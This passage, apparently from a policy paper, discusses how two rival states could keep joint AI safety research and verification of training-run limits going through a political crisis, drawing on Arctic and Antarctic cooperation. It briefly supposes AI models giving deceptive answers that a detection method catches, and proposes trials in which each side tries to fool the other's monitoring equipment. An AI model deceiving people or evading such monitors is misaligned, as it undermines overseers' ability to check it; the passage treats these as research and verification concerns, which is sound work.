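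AI researchers would face similar problems in both of the main rival countries. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage but also led to prosecutions of academics over their Chinese connections. The department charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. In 2025 newspapers reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. Even without a conviction, one well-publicised arrest may frighten other researchers enough to end a collaboration.

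### Preparing AI safety research for a crisis

Before States A and B start joint research, they should decide what each would still have if it stopped. The simplest precaution is for both to keep complete copies of the results, code and test questions, and to exchange updates at least weekly. The polar record supports this fairly directly. The World Data Centres of 1957 exchanged copies that neither superpower could take back, whereas foreign scientists lost access to Russian biodiversity records that they had never copied. Both sides could compare hashes of the files to confirm that their copies matched.

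Copies preserve only what scientists have already found. The bigger loss in the Arctic was new data, and the same would be true of AI. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive answers catches 95% of them in A's models and 70% in B's, because their developers train them differently. If the two kinds of model are equally common, the method catches 82.5% overall. Without B's results, A's researchers would believe the overall figure was 95%, and testing more of their own models would not correct the error.

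A and B should therefore divide the work so that each can continue alone and still produce something the other could use later. Norwegian and Russian scientists do this when they survey their own waters with agreed methods. For AI, each side could run the same written tests on its own models and release only the scores. Both could also test the same published model each year, in a ring test, to check whether their methods had diverged. If A's laboratory scored that model at 80 and B's scored it at 70, a ten-point gap between their private models might come only from the difference in methods.

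Parallel work of this kind makes it easier for each side to manage alone, so each loses less by walking out. Dependence seems to be part of what kept the cod commission and the space station going. A and B can't be fully independent and still have the full incentive to stay that comes from needing each other. The most sensible compromise is probably to make the records and basic tests independent, while keeping one or two valuable activities that need both sides, such as trials in which each tries to fool the other's monitoring equipment.

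They also need a written rule on what a crisis may suspend. The Arctic Council had none, so seven governments stopped everything in March 2022 and spent two years negotiating a return to online meetings. A and B might agree that either could immediately cancel ministers' meetings, visits and new projects, but that data exchanges, scheduled tests and warnings about dangerous incidents would continue. Any wider suspension would end after 90 days unless the government that imposed it renewed it publicly.

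Nobody has tested such a rule in the polar regions. The Council's experience shows only that restarting without one is slow, which is weaker evidence than an example of the rule working. A government under pressure from an angry public could also keep renewing the suspension, but officials would have to defend each renewal. The Council's pause had no end date, and every step that brought Russia back into the work needed the agreement of all eight states. Holding some meetings online from the beginning would also help, since the Arctic groups were better prepared for the break after meeting online during the pandemic.

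Funding should also be planned in advance. Russia contributed much of the money in a Council fund for cleaning up pollution, and some of its contribution is still frozen there. It has also stopped paying its share of the secretariat's costs. A and B should each pay for their own researchers and put a year's joint expenses into a separate account in advance, so that neither could halt the work overnight by missing a payment.

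Verification of the limit on training runs should not depend on the research programme. This separation has been tested in the Antarctic, where the United States could inspect a Russian station while much scientific cooperation with Russia was suspended, because the right to inspect came from a separate article of the treaty and needed no joint project. However, separating the two doesn't protect the science, since the Arctic Council never had inspectors and its work stopped anyway.

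To separate research from inspection, A and B would need different staff and budgets for each, and a clause stating that suspending research does not suspend inspection. Joint research on the monitoring equipment itself is harder to separate. If only the joint laboratory could repair the power meters or update their software, closing it would gradually leave both sides unable to monitor each other. They should keep spare meters and an approved version of the software in both countries, with enough trained people in each inspectorate to use them. This is an inference from how such equipment works, because the polar regimes have nothing like it.

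A separate inspectorate might also make the researchers somewhat safer. If scientists doubled as inspectors, their hosts would have good reason to treat every question as an attempt to find violations. But the cases of Pshenichnov and Mitko suggest that the main danger often comes from the government that has power over the scientist at home, and ordinary immunity for foreign visitors does not protect against that government.

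A and B could go further by giving each participant a signed list of the subjects and data they may share, and promising not to prosecute their own citizens for sharing what is on it. They could hold sensitive meetings in a third country and publish most of the work, so that fewer conversations looked secret. None of this has been tried in polar science, and a government determined to arrest someone could invent a breach of the list. An honest official could still point to the list, and a cautious researcher could use it to help judge the risk before agreeing to take part. Where the list can't make the work reasonably safe, researchers should be free to refuse, and the programme should drop that project.
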